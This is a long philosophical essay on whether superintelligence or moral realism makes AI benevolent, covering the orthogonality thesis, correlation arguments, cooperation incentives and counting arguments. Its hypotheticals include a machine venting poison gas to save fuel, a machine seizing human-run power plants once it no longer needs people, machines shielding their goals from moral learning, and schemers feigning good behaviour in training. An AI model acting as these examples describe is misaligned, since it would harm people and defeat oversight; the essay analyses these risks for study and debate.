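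There is still a fact about what is in the barrel, and seven would still be prime if a machine refused to believe it. So even if, for any moral argument, some possible mind will reject it, that is no evidence against objective morality. Anyone who thinks it refutes moral realism has to explain why it doesn't refute arithmetic too.

Yudkowsky concludes only that validity and objectivity, whatever they are, can't depend on an argument that compels every physically possible mind. *La logique peut-elle mouvoir l'esprit?* similarly agrees with Lewis Carroll's tortoise that logic alone can't force a mind to accept a conclusion, but still holds that people *ought* to reason by modus ponens.

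So a moral realist can accept everything Yudkowsky has argued up to this point. There may be moral truths that some minds will never believe, just as there are such truths about barrels. But the realist can't assume that every machine will come to believe true moral claims.

### Only rational minds

Many realists never assumed that an argument could persuade every possible mind. One reader of *No Universally Compelling Arguments* was puzzled that Yudkowsky thought anyone did, since we come across irrational minds every day. This reader thought he should have criticized the view that some arguments would convince any *sufficiently rational* mind. Another reader answered that few people would explicitly claim to have an argument that should convince anyone, but most present their arguments as if they had one.

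The objection is a good one because the necessity claim is only about superintelligences. A rock and Carroll's tortoise are therefore not counterexamples, and the machine with the grey man is one only if it is still superintelligent with him inside.

The restriction to rational minds can also become a trick if "rational" is defined to include accepting the moral argument. That definition would have the same problem as the richer definition of intelligence. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky similarly complains about people who say that anything that doesn't think their way is "by definition" not a mind. So "rational" here has to mean skilled at predicting and planning.

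The argument against the realist therefore needs an extra premise:

*For any moral argument, there could be a mind that is unmoved by it and still predicts and plans as well as any superintelligence.*

Without this premise, Yudkowsky's argument shows only that some possible machines would ignore the moral truth, and those machines might all be too badly damaged to matter.

### What a planner can do without

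A machine that runs a chemical plant might believe that if the valve is open, the tank will overflow, and that the valve is open. If it can't use modus ponens or some equivalent, it won't expect the tank to overflow. It will have the same trouble with everything else it knows. Even if it believes that closing the valve would prevent a flood, it can't infer what will happen when it closes the valve, so it could hardly plan at all.

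Armstrong thinks an intelligent agent could have the goal of disproving modus ponens within classical logic, and that it would quickly realize this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent. But the agent would need modus ponens, or something like it, to work that out.

Bad assumptions about evidence also make a mind worse at getting what it wants, whatever that is. Suppose the mind that said 2/7 always expects the color it has seen less often, and 80% of the balls are red. If it bets on white at even odds every time, it will lose about four bets in five.

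Suppose the machine at the plant rejects the claim that suffering is bad. It could save fuel by venting poisonous gas over a nearby town. It can predict where the gas will drift, how many people it will hurt, how much pain they will feel, and what the survivors will do to the plant. It can make these predictions without accepting that pain is bad, as long as it knows that people hate pain.

The standard formula for rational choice separates the two kinds of rejection. A planner gives each possible action a this score and takes the action with the highest one:

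score(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the planner takes action a, and U(o) is how much the planner values it. A machine that can't use modus ponens or learn from experience will get P wrong, whereas a machine that rejects "suffering is bad" differs from one that accepts it only in U.

Suppose venting the gas would certainly save fuel worth 50 points and hurt 20 people, and doing nothing scores zero. A machine that subtracts 10 points for each person hurt gives venting a score of 50 − 200 = −150, so it doesn't vent the gas. A machine that subtracts nothing gives venting a score of 50, so it vents the gas. Both machines make the same predictions about what will happen. The indifferent machine doesn't need a grey man, because no step in its calculation counts the suffering.

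A more recent comment on *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, written in light of progress in machine learning, makes the same distinction. To do general tasks, a machine needs an accurate model of the world, so with enough evidence it will tend to believe that the sky is blue. It will also know what people tend to value, but the commenter doesn't expect that knowledge to give it the same values.

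The realist from the earlier exchange objected that ethics and intelligence are connected, because ethics is a way of organizing agents so that the whole system performs well. On this view, an AI that murdered people at random would lose the benefit of having them around. That benefit may give a machine a reason to cooperate with people while they are useful to it, but not a reason to think that suffering is bad.

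A more serious objection is that the formula assumes P and U are separate, which Heylighen and Railton give some reason to doubt. Armstrong's construction of agents with arbitrary goals depends on the same assumption, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't support the orthogonality thesis independently of Armstrong's.

The unmoved mind doesn't have to be flawless, though, because, as Bostrom points out, an agent could be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain. An agent whose indifference to suffering made it somewhat worse at comforting the bereaved, for example, could still be a superb engineer and strategist. The realist has to show that this indifference would severely damage an agent's abilities in every possible design. Rejecting modus ponens certainly would, because a planner uses the rule constantly, whatever it is planning, but it is hard to see where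 a planner would need "suffering is bad" in the same way.

Armstrong notes that nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block detonation because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave the same way. If the bomb chooses by the formula above, making it smarter improves its predictions and its search for plans. It will know much more about the people it is about to kill, but this knowledge won't change U.

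### Which claims the argument blocks

Even without the extra premise, the construction rules out the most ambitious hope, that some moral principle is so compelling that any machine, whatever its design, will adopt it on hearing it. With the premise, the argument also refutes the necessity claim and the Tall Order, because a superintelligence could be unmoved by the moral truth. A realist can still deny the premise, but needs a better reason than that morality is objective.

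The argument has no bearing on how likely benevolence is. Any mind that accepts a moral argument has a possible twin that rejects it because of the grey man inside, and installing the blue woman would just as easily give a mind that rejects the argument a twin that accepts it. The construction therefore can't show which kind of mind is more common, much less which kind people will build.

Yudkowsky allows that some arguments might convince any neurologically intact human, because humans are so alike. The same could be true of the machines people actually build, if those machines are also similar to one another. One reader expected programmers to give an AI assumptions and ways of arguing that they accept, so that it would reach conclusions they accept too. Another thought that if AIs had to survive on their own and compete for resources, the highly intelligent ones might vary less than humans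 do. Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with both predictions, though only the first gives much reason to expect kindness.

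## "If morality is objective, benevolence is likely"

Someone who gives up on proving that *every* superintelligence would be good can still think that most of them would be, provided that moral realism is true. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a post on LessWrong, argues for this in six steps:

1. There are true facts about morality.
2. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs.
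3. So they tend to have more true *moral* beliefs.
4. Moral beliefs constrain final goals, because believing that something is wrong is a very good reason, and a motive, not to do it.
5. So superintelligent agents will probably have final goals that fit their moral beliefs, which are probably true.
6. So superintelligent agents are likely to be moral.

Unlike the Tall Order, this argument allows for exceptions. The post's author says in a footnote that other motives could outweigh the moral one, so even a perfectly rational agent might not be moral. The author also concedes that the argument doesn't work against Yudkowsky's weak form of the thesis, which requires only that a paperclip maximizer be possible.

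Given these concessions, the title is too strong. The author is arguing against Armstrong's version of the thesis, which is about the goals a highly intelligent agent *could* have. If a superintelligence could want paperclips more than it wants to be good, Armstrong is right, however rare such machines are. But step 6 would be very good news even if the title is wrong.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar case in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), which opens by quoting the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson finds it strange that a paperclip maximizer would master human moral philosophy to deceive people but never use it to question its own goal. "I acknowledge that this is possible," he writes. "I deny that it's trivial." Bentham's Bulldog is about 85% confident in moral realism and about 50% confident in the orthogonality thesis, but still sees an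 8% chance that AI will end humanity.

### A chain of tendencies

It is tempting to reason that if intelligence goes with true moral belief, and true moral belief goes with moral motivation, then intelligence must go with moral motivation. Correlations don't work that way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that both correlations are 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation r between intelligence and motivation then has to lie in this range:

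0.6 × 0.6 − (1 − 0.6²) ≤ r ≤ 0.6 × 0.6 + (1 − 0.6²)

That is 0.36 plus or minus 0.64, or anywhere from −0.28 to 1. More intelligent machines could be *less* moral on average even though both links are fairly strong.

*When is correlation transitive?*, another LessWrong post, explains the limits with geometry. It represents each trait as an arrow, and the correlation between two traits is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.6 is an angle of about 53 degrees. If intelligence and motivation each lie 53 degrees from moral belief, they might point in the same direction, or they might lie on opposite sides of it, 106 degrees apart, which would make their correlation about −0.28.

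A machine could end up at the bottom of the range if intelligence has a second effect on motivation. Measure everything in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that

motivation = 1.2 × moral belief − 1 × intelligence

In this example, learning moral truths always makes a machine more moral. But intelligence also directly reduces its moral motivation, perhaps because cleverer machines find better excuses. A machine one standard deviation above average in intelligence can be expected to have moral beliefs 0.6 above average in accuracy. These beliefs add 0.72 to its motivation, but its intelligence subtracts 1, so its motivation ends up 0.28 below average.

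That is the worst case. The post describes the links as causal, and if intelligence affects motivation only by improving moral beliefs, the correlation between intelligence and motivation is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, assuming the effects are linear. This would be a real tendency, but it would leave 87% of the variation in motivation unexplained. If both correlations were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the correlation between intelligence and motivation could not be lower than 0.62. So the argument needs either very strong links or some reason to think that intelligence has no separate effect that works against morality.

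One commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* looked for an overall correlation between intelligence and benevolence in humans using PersonalityMap, a website that predicts how survey answers correlate. The site predicted no meaningful relationship between scores on the ACT, an American college entrance exam, and statements about doing good. This is very weak evidence, since the correlations are a model's predictions and people were describing their own morality.

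Even a strong correlation wouldn't make benevolence likely. If 1% of ordinary machines and 10% of superintelligences were benevolent, benevolence would be ten times as common among superintelligences, but 90% of them would still not be benevolent. Another commenter made this objection to step 6, which goes from a series of "directional effects" to a claim about what is likely. The commenter thought these effects might dominate as intelligence increased without limit, but that a machine just able to disempower humanity could be very far from that limit.

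### Would a superintelligence find the moral truth?

Step 3 assumes that an agent good at finding truths in general will also be good at finding moral truths. Bentham's Bulldog defends this by comparing morality with mathematics. A machine able to take over the world would surely know calculus, and would know that there can't be married bachelors. It could work these out even though they aren't facts about physical objects, so by the same reasoning it could work out moral facts too.

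The philosopher Richard Y. Chappell, a moral realist himself, disagreed in the comments on the essay. He distinguishes following good procedures, such as weighing evidence and avoiding contradictions, which is roughly what intelligence is, from responding correctly to the reasons there are. Good procedures might be enough to rule out married bachelors, if every false view about what is possible is incoherent. But a false moral view can apparently be coherent.

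Chappell pictures all possible beliefs as a giant spider web with many centers, each a coherent set of beliefs. Reasoning moves a thinker along a strand toward some center, but nothing marks the true one, and from most starting points a thinker would probably never reach it. Bentham's Bulldog answered that reasoning not only makes existing beliefs coherent but also lets people grasp deep new truths. Both may describe something real about human reasoning, but step 3 requires a machine to grasp moral truths from wherever it starts, and the essay's main evidence for this is that people have done it.

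The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related argument. He imagines a robot called Rosie, whose goal is to maximize whatever a sealed envelope says is good. Rosie lives in a simulation, and the envelope sits outside it, unopened, on the desk of her creator, Ed. Rosie has strong intuitions that the envelope favors helium. Then Ed tells her where they came from. He asked Angela Merkel what reminded her of apple pie, and her answer had to do with helium.

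Rosie now has no idea what is in the envelope. Her intuitions aren't evidence about it, because nothing connects Merkel's associations with its contents. Being more intelligent wouldn't help, since reflecting on her intuitions would only make her enthusiasm for helium more consistent.

Carlsmith thinks people would be in Rosie's position if the standard form of "non-naturalist" realism were true. On that view, moral facts exist outside the natural world and don't affect anything in it, including what anyone believes. A superintelligence would be just as cut off from them. Some realists reply that evolution led people to value survival, that survival really is good, and that human moral beliefs are therefore roughly right. Carlsmith answers that it would still be a lucky coincidence that evolution favored something good. Even if the reply works for people, it doesn't work for a machine whose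 values came from a reward for making paperclips. The machine could study human moral beliefs, but it would need a reason to trust them over its own.

Other kinds of realism make moral facts easier to access. On one such view, minds can somehow detect them, almost as eyes detect light. Carlsmith considers this the best hope for non-naturalists, but it commits them to risky predictions about the natural world. They should probably expect aliens who eat their babies to realize eventually that this is wrong. They might also have to expect a machine trained to maximize helium to reason its way to maximizing happiness. Carlsmith doesn't believe a paperclip maximizer would do this.

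Naturalist realists identify moral facts with facts about the natural world, such as what makes people flourish. This avoids Rosie's problem, because a superintelligence could learn such facts by observation. It is less clear why learning them would motivate a machine that doesn't already care whether people flourish.

A machine that can't feel pain might also have trouble learning that pain is bad. One sympathetic reader of the LessWrong copy of *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* said this was their main worry. Bentham's Bulldog had suggested that an AI smart enough to destroy the world might well be conscious, or might work out the value of pleasure without feeling it. It might even try to become conscious, as people might seek out a new feeling if many aliens told them it was the only thing worth having. This last suggestion works only if the AI already wants to find out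 what is worth having.

*A testable approach to AI value alignment* proposes an experiment that bears directly on step 3. Researchers would check whether AI systems agree more about ethics as they become more intelligent, even when their training data contains no moral information. Such data would be hard to find, since people put moral judgments into almost everything they write. And if the systems did agree, it might be because they have similar designs rather than because they had all found the same truth. More recently, Bentham's Bulldog similarly admitted in *Can AI do philosophy?* that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, so it is less clear how an AI would come to know them.

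### Would it act on what it found?

Step 4 relies on internalism, and the post's author admits that a strong externalist could reject it. Bentham's Bulldog goes further, arguing that even an overriding desire for paperclips would give way because a machine that experienced pleasure would see that pleasure was more worth producing, much as people overcome evolved feelings of disgust by thinking about them. A LessWrong reader asked why a paperclip maximizer that can feel pleasure wouldn't feel it only while making paperclips. The question seems fair, because evolution tied much of human pleasure to things that helped our ancestors reproduce, and training could tie a machine's pleasure to whatever it rewards.

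William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the most developed case for doubting that moral knowledge will bring moral motivation, in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They ask whether future people will reach "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", in which most people with power come to understand what makes the future good and are significantly motivated to bring it about. A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought that even a global dictator would develop this understanding and motivation under the right conditions.

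MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that objective morality would make benevolence likely, although they think AI will very likely become better at ethical reasoning than any human. If moral realism is true, they expect the correct morality to strike most people as very weird, even alien. They therefore think realism makes people more likely to share the same true moral beliefs, but less likely to want to act on them. If moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate people (externalism), people could learn the truth and not care. If they do (internalism), people may prefer not to learn it, just as they avoid lectures about how much they ought to give to charity.

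If moral realism is false, there is no moral truth for everyone to find, and MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason to expect people who start from different values and reflect in different ways to reach the same moral views. Even two people who both became utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that includes many nobody has ever had. Shared human preferences are too weak a guide to make them agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

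This argument is mainly about people with AI advisers, so only some of it applies to the AI systems themselves. People may ignore moral advice because they are selfish, or because they choose advisers who share their worldview, as politicians do. Neither reason need apply to a machine. The moral truth could also be alien to a machine, but how alien would depend on what the machine already wants. A paperclip maximizer might find a morality of kindness to humans as unwelcome as humans would find one that required them to make paperclips.

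The point about avoidance may apply even more to machines than to people. A machine that judges the future by its present goal, like the agent Everitt and colleagues described, has reason to avoid any knowledge that would turn it away from that goal. It could avoid reading about ethics, or hand moral questions to a separate system that reports only how people will react. But it would need to foresee that learning the moral truth could change its goal, and it might learn that truth early in training, before it was able to foresee this.

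MacAskill and Moorhouse also frame the question without the word "realism". They ask whether beings with very different starting points, such as humans, aliens and AIs, would reach the same ethical views under the right conditions, or whether humans would agree only with other humans. If starting points matter that much, a machine's values will depend on how people build it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's pessimism doesn't directly apply to benevolence, because they set a much higher standard. They ask whether the future will achieve most of the value it could, and they think fairly small moral disagreements could lose nearly all of it. Two machines could disagree about the best possible experience while both caring about people and leaving them alive. MacAskill and Moorhouse would count that as a failure to converge, but both machines could still be benevolent.

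### Would the truth be good for humans?

"Moral" in step 6 doesn't mean "benevolent", as the hedonium example shows. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) lists the premises behind trust in intelligent machines, including that the true moral claims would be good for humans if AIs applied them. It calls betting humanity's future on all of them "folly".

Like Dung, Bentham's Bulldog thought in 2023 that people shouldn't try to avoid extinction if it is objectively good. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) suggests a compromise like the one in Bostrom's book, in which humans keep the solar system and AIs that reflect on ethics decide how to use the rest of the universe. Again, a machine would agree only if the moral truth allowed it or people still had something to bargain with.

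The newer essay argues that almost every past society has made terrible moral mistakes, so today's societies probably have too, and that wise AIs could correct them. This is a good reason to want a machine that knows more about ethics than people do. But if people have often been wrong about morality, the moral truth is also harder to predict, and they can rely less on their sense that it would protect them.

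Bentham's Bulldog also says that before people hand important decisions to AIs, there should be strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, and the AIs should be genuinely interested in finding moral truths. The essay urges companies and governments to *make* AIs virtuous and eager to reflect. This advice is compatible with the hope that intelligence itself would help, but doesn't rely on it.

### Putting numbers on the premises

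To see how much the conclusion depends on each premise, one can assign a probability to each. The following numbers are made up.

| Premise | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| There are moral truths | 70% |
| If there are, a superintelligence knows them | 80% |
| If it knows them, they move it strongly enough to govern what it does | 60% |
| If it acts on them, they favor the good of humans | 80% |

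Multiplying them gives 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 27%, so the whole chain probably fails even though each premise is more likely than not. The four numbers would have to average about 84% for the chain to have even odds of holding. A more confident person might start with Bentham's Bulldog's 85% for realism and give the other three premises 90% each, which comes to 62%. So the argument makes benevolence likely only for someone who is quite sure of every premise.

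Bentham's Bulldog uses a wager to try to raise the probability of moral realism from 85% to 92.5%. If realism is false, the argument goes, nothing matters, so people can ignore that case. Bentham's Bulldog gives this reasoning a 50% chance of being right and so halves the 15% chance that realism is false. This is a mistake, because a wager can give people a reason to plan for one possibility over another, but it can't make moral truths more likely to exist, and a superintelligence can't discover moral truths that don't exist. One LessWrong reader also denied that nothing matters without realism, since someone can reject realism and still not want humanity to die.

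The numbers also depend on one another, so taking each from a separate opinion poll would be wrong. If Dung is right that realists lean toward externalism, anyone who relies on expert opinion for the first premise should expect less support for the third than internalism's overall popularity suggests.

The kind of realism matters even more. Suppose the 70% chance of realism consists of a 20% chance that minds can detect moral facts and a 50% chance that moral facts exist but have no effect on anyone's beliefs. If a superintelligence has a 95% chance of knowing the moral truth in the first case and a 10% chance in the second, the chance that moral truths exist *and* it knows them is 0.19 + 0.05, or 24%, compared with 56% in the table. The whole chain then has about a 12% chance of holding.

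A critic can block this version of the claim by giving a good reason to lower any one of these four probabilities. Rosie's envelope is a reason to doubt access, the avoidance problem is a reason to doubt either access or motivation, and hedonium is a reason to doubt content. Pointing out that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible isn't enough, because it would still be possible if all four probabilities were 99%.

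Blocking the argument wouldn't show that benevolence is unlikely, because a machine could become benevolent without being moved by moral truth. With the numbers in the table, there is a 34% chance that moral truth governs what the machine does. In that case, the machine is benevolent only if moral truth favors humans, which the table gives an 80% chance. Suppose that, in all other cases, good training gives the machine a 50% chance of being benevolent. The influence of moral truth then raises its overall chance to about 60%. But if training alone would succeed 90% of the time, that influence lowers the overall chance to about 87%.

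## "Intelligence tends to bring benevolence"

A machine might also become kind as it becomes intelligent, without discovering any moral truth. Anything that learns about the world has to learn what to pay attention to, and the philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that responding properly to evidence and responding properly to what matters ethically may have a common root. If they do, an intelligent system's ethical responses would be, in a passage that Dung quotes, "not easily removed without serious impairment" of its other abilities.

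A robot that looks after an old man may need to predict whether he will take his medicine. To do that, it has to notice that he is frightened, hates being ordered about, and trusts his daughter. A kind nurse would notice the same things. A robot that couldn't notice them would be worse at both predicting what he will do and caring for him.

Railton describes what happens by default, and allows that someone could build a superintelligence without morality. His proposal is therefore consistent with the orthogonality thesis, though Dung thinks it conflicts with the thesis's spirit, because it would make a superintelligence with bad goals very unlikely. Dung replies that understanding morality doesn't make a machine care about it. That is a good reply, but Railton could answer that understanding and caring are hard to separate while a system is learning, even if they are easy to separate in theory.

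"Responding" to an old man's fear can mean noticing it or being moved by it. The common root is plausible for noticing, but a con man notices fear too. Railton's proposal therefore supports the tendency claim only if a learner that notices fear without being moved by it learns less about the world.

### When kindness pays

*Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) examines three other ways in which intelligence might lead a machine to treat people better. The machine might treat them well because it gets something in return, acquire a lasting disposition to treat them well, or come to value their welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman conclude that each of these is either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent machine unless its designers deliberately bring it about.

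People often cooperate for what they get in return. The LessWrong wiki entry *Benevolence* (JoshuaFox, 2012) mentions immediate benefits, a good reputation, and society's rewards and punishments. An intelligent agent should be better than a stupid one at seeing these benefits, especially the distant ones. But the entry adds that they give a machine a reason to be good to people only while the two have roughly equal power.

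An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose a machine designs medicines, and people run the power plants it needs. The machine gets 3 points for each month that both sides keep to this arrangement. It could instead seize the plants and get 5 points that month, but people would never work with it again, and from then on it would get only x points a month on its own. After each month, the situation has a 90% chance of lasting another, so the machine can expect ten months in all.

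Keeping the arrangement: 10 × 3 = 30

Seizing the plants: 5 + 9x

At first the machine can do little by itself, and x is 1. Seizing the plants would bring 14 points in total, fewer than cooperating would, so it cooperates. A less intelligent machine that looked only at the current month would seize the plants, because that brings 5 points that month and cooperating brings 3. Up to this point, then, intelligence has improved the machine's behavior.

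Then the machine learns to build robots that can run the plants, and x rises. Once x reaches 2.8, seizing the plants brings 30.2 points, and the machine breaks the arrangement. People are still useful to it, since working with them brings 3 points a month and working alone brings 2.8, but they are no longer useful enough to be worth waiting for. The machine's goals have stayed the same throughout and never included the good of people.

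Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. If a machine is a thousand times better than people at designing chips but only twice as good at cleaning, it gains by designing chips and paying people to clean. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, argue that these gains protect people only if the machine can't, or won't, get rid of them and trade with something better.

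The principle also guarantees only that people could find work at some wage, which may be too low to live on. Sotala and Yampolskiy take an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain's population of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, but by 1924 the internal combustion engine had reduced it to fewer than two million. Clark points out that every horse could have kept its job at a low enough wage, but that wage wouldn't have paid for its feed.

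Because people, unlike horses, own property, the economist Robin Hanson cares less about what machines want than about whether they obey the law. If machines respect property rights, humanity could live on its accumulated wealth, much as retirees live on theirs even though younger people could in principle band together and take it. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that a much cleverer machine could respect everyone's property and still ruin people by talking them into bad deals or selling them addictive substances. The comparison with retirees also leaves out that workers who protect pensions expect to be old one day, and that most of them love someone who is already old.

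### Lasting dispositions and changes of heart

Someone who is honest only when it benefits them is hard to trust, so being honest by nature can be an advantage. Bostrom's example is a machine that adopts promise-keeping as a final goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) that a machine with general intelligence might also rewrite its goals to get better at cooperating and bargaining.

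Miller and colleagues' list of motives also includes making threats, and both resisting and engaging in blackmail. Fewer enemies will cross a machine that everyone knows to be vengeful, so the same reasoning could lead a machine to adopt a lasting grudge as easily as a lasting loyalty. They also note that the machine's utility function would have to be at least partly observable. Two machines that can read each other's code might make themselves perfectly trustworthy to each other and have no reason to include people, who can't read the code and may have nothing to offer.

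Miller and colleagues think this drive conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, because the machine's intelligence would influence which goals it ended up with. The title of the journal version refers only to the *strong* orthogonality thesis. This narrower title is better, because a machine with no one to bargain with would lack this drive, and the weaker form of the thesis requires only one such machine.

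The remaining possibility is that a machine comes to value kindness itself. People who start being kind for a reward sometimes do, an idea that JoshuaFox attributes to Immanuel Kant. The wiki entry considers this unlikely in a powerful machine, because a machine that replaced its final goal with kindness would achieve less of what it wants now. Bostrom calls this reason goal-content integrity.

That reason applies to a machine that already has a settled goal and can protect it. A young child learns to share without first checking whether sharing serves some deeper purpose, and a machine in training may learn to help people in the same way. If its trainers reward it for helping long before it can plan its own future, helping could turn from a means into an end. So Fox and Shulman's pessimism seems too strong if they meant it to cover every kind of machine. But the machine's kindness would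 come from what its trainers chose to reward, which fits Fox and Shulman's view that designers have to bring it about.

### Cannon's reply

Fox also gave a talk on the paper, and the blogger Lincoln Cannon responded in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010). Cannon agrees that engineers should build benevolence in rather than wait for it to emerge, but disputes several of the arguments.

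Fox had used horses to show that being useful gives the weaker side little protection. Cannon answers that the growing influence of the animal rights movement suggests a broader view. People do now pass laws to protect animals that can neither reward nor punish them. But those people could already feel sorry for a suffering animal, and many others who are just as clever eat factory-farmed chicken. The movement shows what can happen when people apply intelligence to sympathy they already have.

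Cannon also doubts that a superintelligence with a simple goal would destroy everything around it, because a machine whose goal is to win at chess, make money or cure cancer would fail if it destroyed the conditions that make these things possible. This argument has some force for curing cancer, if the goal requires living patients. It has less force for chess, because a machine can play against another machine, and none for calculating pi.

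Cannon thinks evolutionary pressures have pushed humans toward more benevolence, and he is unsure whether a civilization could survive long enough to become superintelligent without continuing in that direction. If a civilization needs a certain amount of benevolence to avoid destroying itself, then the superintelligent civilizations that exist will tend to have it.

That would be a real tendency, but it concerns how the members of a civilization treat one another. A civilization of very peaceful humans could still build a machine that doesn't care about them. And a machine that has already disposed of its rivals doesn't have to get along with anybody to last.

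### Are clever people kinder?

Most people who expect intelligence to bring benevolence are thinking of humans. Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Dung repeats this point and adds that most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population, but names the physicist Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception.

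The observation is suggestive, but it is hard to know how much of it is due to intelligence. A law of April 1933 expelled most Jewish academics from their posts, so many of those who left had no choice, and they had every reason to oppose Hitler. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were enthusiastic Nazis. Great scientists also tended to have colleagues in several countries and could find work abroad, which made it easier to reject a nationalist movement. A fair test would compare people who differed in intelligence but were otherwise in the same position.

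Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave people a reasoning test that involved completing visual patterns. They then put high scorers and low scorers into separate groups to play the prisoner's dilemma for money. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, each got 48 units, and if neither did, each got 25. If only one cooperated, that player got 12 and the other got 50.

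After every round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another. The groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but over the session cooperation rose to a very high level among the high scorers and declined among the low scorers.

More intelligent people cooperate more, at least in this game. But when the experimenters shortened the games by lowering the chance of another round to 50%, the difference between the groups disappeared. Against a partner who retaliates forever, a player in the longer games can expect 192 units from always cooperating and 125 from cheating at once, a difference of 67. In the shorter games, the figures are 96 and 75, a difference of only 21. The high scorers responded to this smaller advantage. If they had been cooperating out of kindness, the length of the game should have mattered less.

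Groups of more agreeable people also cooperated more, but only for a while, whereas the effect of intelligence lasted. People who scored higher on intelligence were apparently better at working out, and remembering, that a small gain now would hurt them later. The same skill kept the machine from seizing the power plants when it still needed people.

Research on psychopathy is more relevant to motives, because psychopathy tests partly measure callousness. In a meta-analysis, *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems*, Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and overall psychopathy. More intelligent people are slightly less psychopathic on average, but intelligence accounts for only about half a percent of the variation. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 48% of the more intelligent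 half of people would score above average on psychopathy, compared with 52% of the less intelligent half.

More intelligent people tended to score slightly lower on the emotional traits of psychopathy, such as callousness and lack of remorse, but slightly higher on the interpersonal traits, which include superficial charm and manipulation.

The result on callousness is in the direction Railton's proposal would predict. But he suggested that removing ethical responsiveness would cause serious impairment, and people who lack much of it seem to have only slightly lower general intelligence. Intelligence tests may not measure the abilities that matter, such as learning from other people over many years, but then the evidence for serious impairment has to come from somewhere else.

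### What carries over to machines

The human findings are about people who already have a great deal in common. Nearly everyone can feel sympathy and shame, depended on others as a child, and lives among others who are about as powerful as they are. Among them, an extra twenty IQ points may help a person see that a distant stranger suffers just as a neighbor does. But this only extends a concern for others that the person already has, and a machine may have no such concern.

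Any agent with long-term plans has a reason to maintain an arrangement that benefits it, whatever its goals. This reason depends least on being human, so it should carry over best to non-human agents. Unfortunately, it disappears when people have nothing left to offer.

The range of human intelligence is narrow compared with the gap between a human and a superintelligence, so even a strong correlation between intelligence and benevolence in humans would be weak evidence about minds far outside that range. No human has ever been intelligent enough to manage without other people, so there are no data on how such a person would behave.

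### Counting goals

Pessimists argue instead that a superintelligence will probably want something that has nothing to do with human welfare, because most things a mind could want are like that. Cannon reports that Fox made a version of this point in his talk, saying that humans could survive in only a very narrow set of the possible arrangements of the atoms in the universe.

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) rejects a similar argument, which he attributes to the research group that Yudkowsky had co-founded. As he summarizes it, an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably become superhuman quickly, and its design would come from the "vast majority of mind-architectures" that don't fit human values well enough to keep people happy and alive. Goertzel thought the argument made sense given its premises,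 but he didn't accept them.

As Byrnes pointed out to Cooper, programmers don't pick from the possibilities at random, so the premise about the vast majority may well be true and still not support the conclusion.

A 2016 post on Econlib, an economics site, more bluntly calls Yudkowsky's warning that AI is "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or species is automatically nice, including humans. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because people also keep one another in check, and they have been hard on species that couldn't restrain them. But the post is right that the lack of a guarantee doesn't make disaster highly probable.

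Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope developed the most thorough criticism in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They mainly criticize the argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Some people conclude this because many different aims would give an AI a reason to scheme, while relatively few would make it sincerely do what its trainers want. Belrose and Pope reply that an equally good counting argument would prove that machine learning doesn't work.

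To see why, imagine a program that has to label strings of ten binary digits as "yes" or "no". There are 1,024 such strings, and the programmers give it the correct labels for 500 of them. It could label the other 524 in 2^524 ways, all of which fit the labels it was given. Only one of these is entirely correct, and the overwhelming majority get about half of the 524 strings wrong. A counting argument would therefore predict that the program will do no better than chance on new strings. In practice, neural networks often do very well on new cases when there is a regular pattern to find. Training favors some solutions over others, and counting the possible solutions doesn't take this into account.

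Counting also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Benevolence is one of two options if the list is "cares about people" and "doesn't", but one of about a million if "doesn't" is split into separate entries for paperclips, staples, digits of pi and so on. Treating every entry as equally likely therefore lets whoever writes the list determine the probability of benevolence, even though the machine is the same.

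Defenders of counting can answer that this example relies on counting the wrong things. A network's behavior depends on millions of adjustable numbers, and far more settings of those numbers produce simple patterns than produce any particular jumble of labels. Someone who counted settings, or gave simpler solutions more weight, would have predicted that networks generalize. This is a good answer, but it makes the prediction depend on how the possibilities are weighted, and choosing the right weighting requires knowing how training behaves. No one has a comparable weighting for the final goals of a superintelligence.

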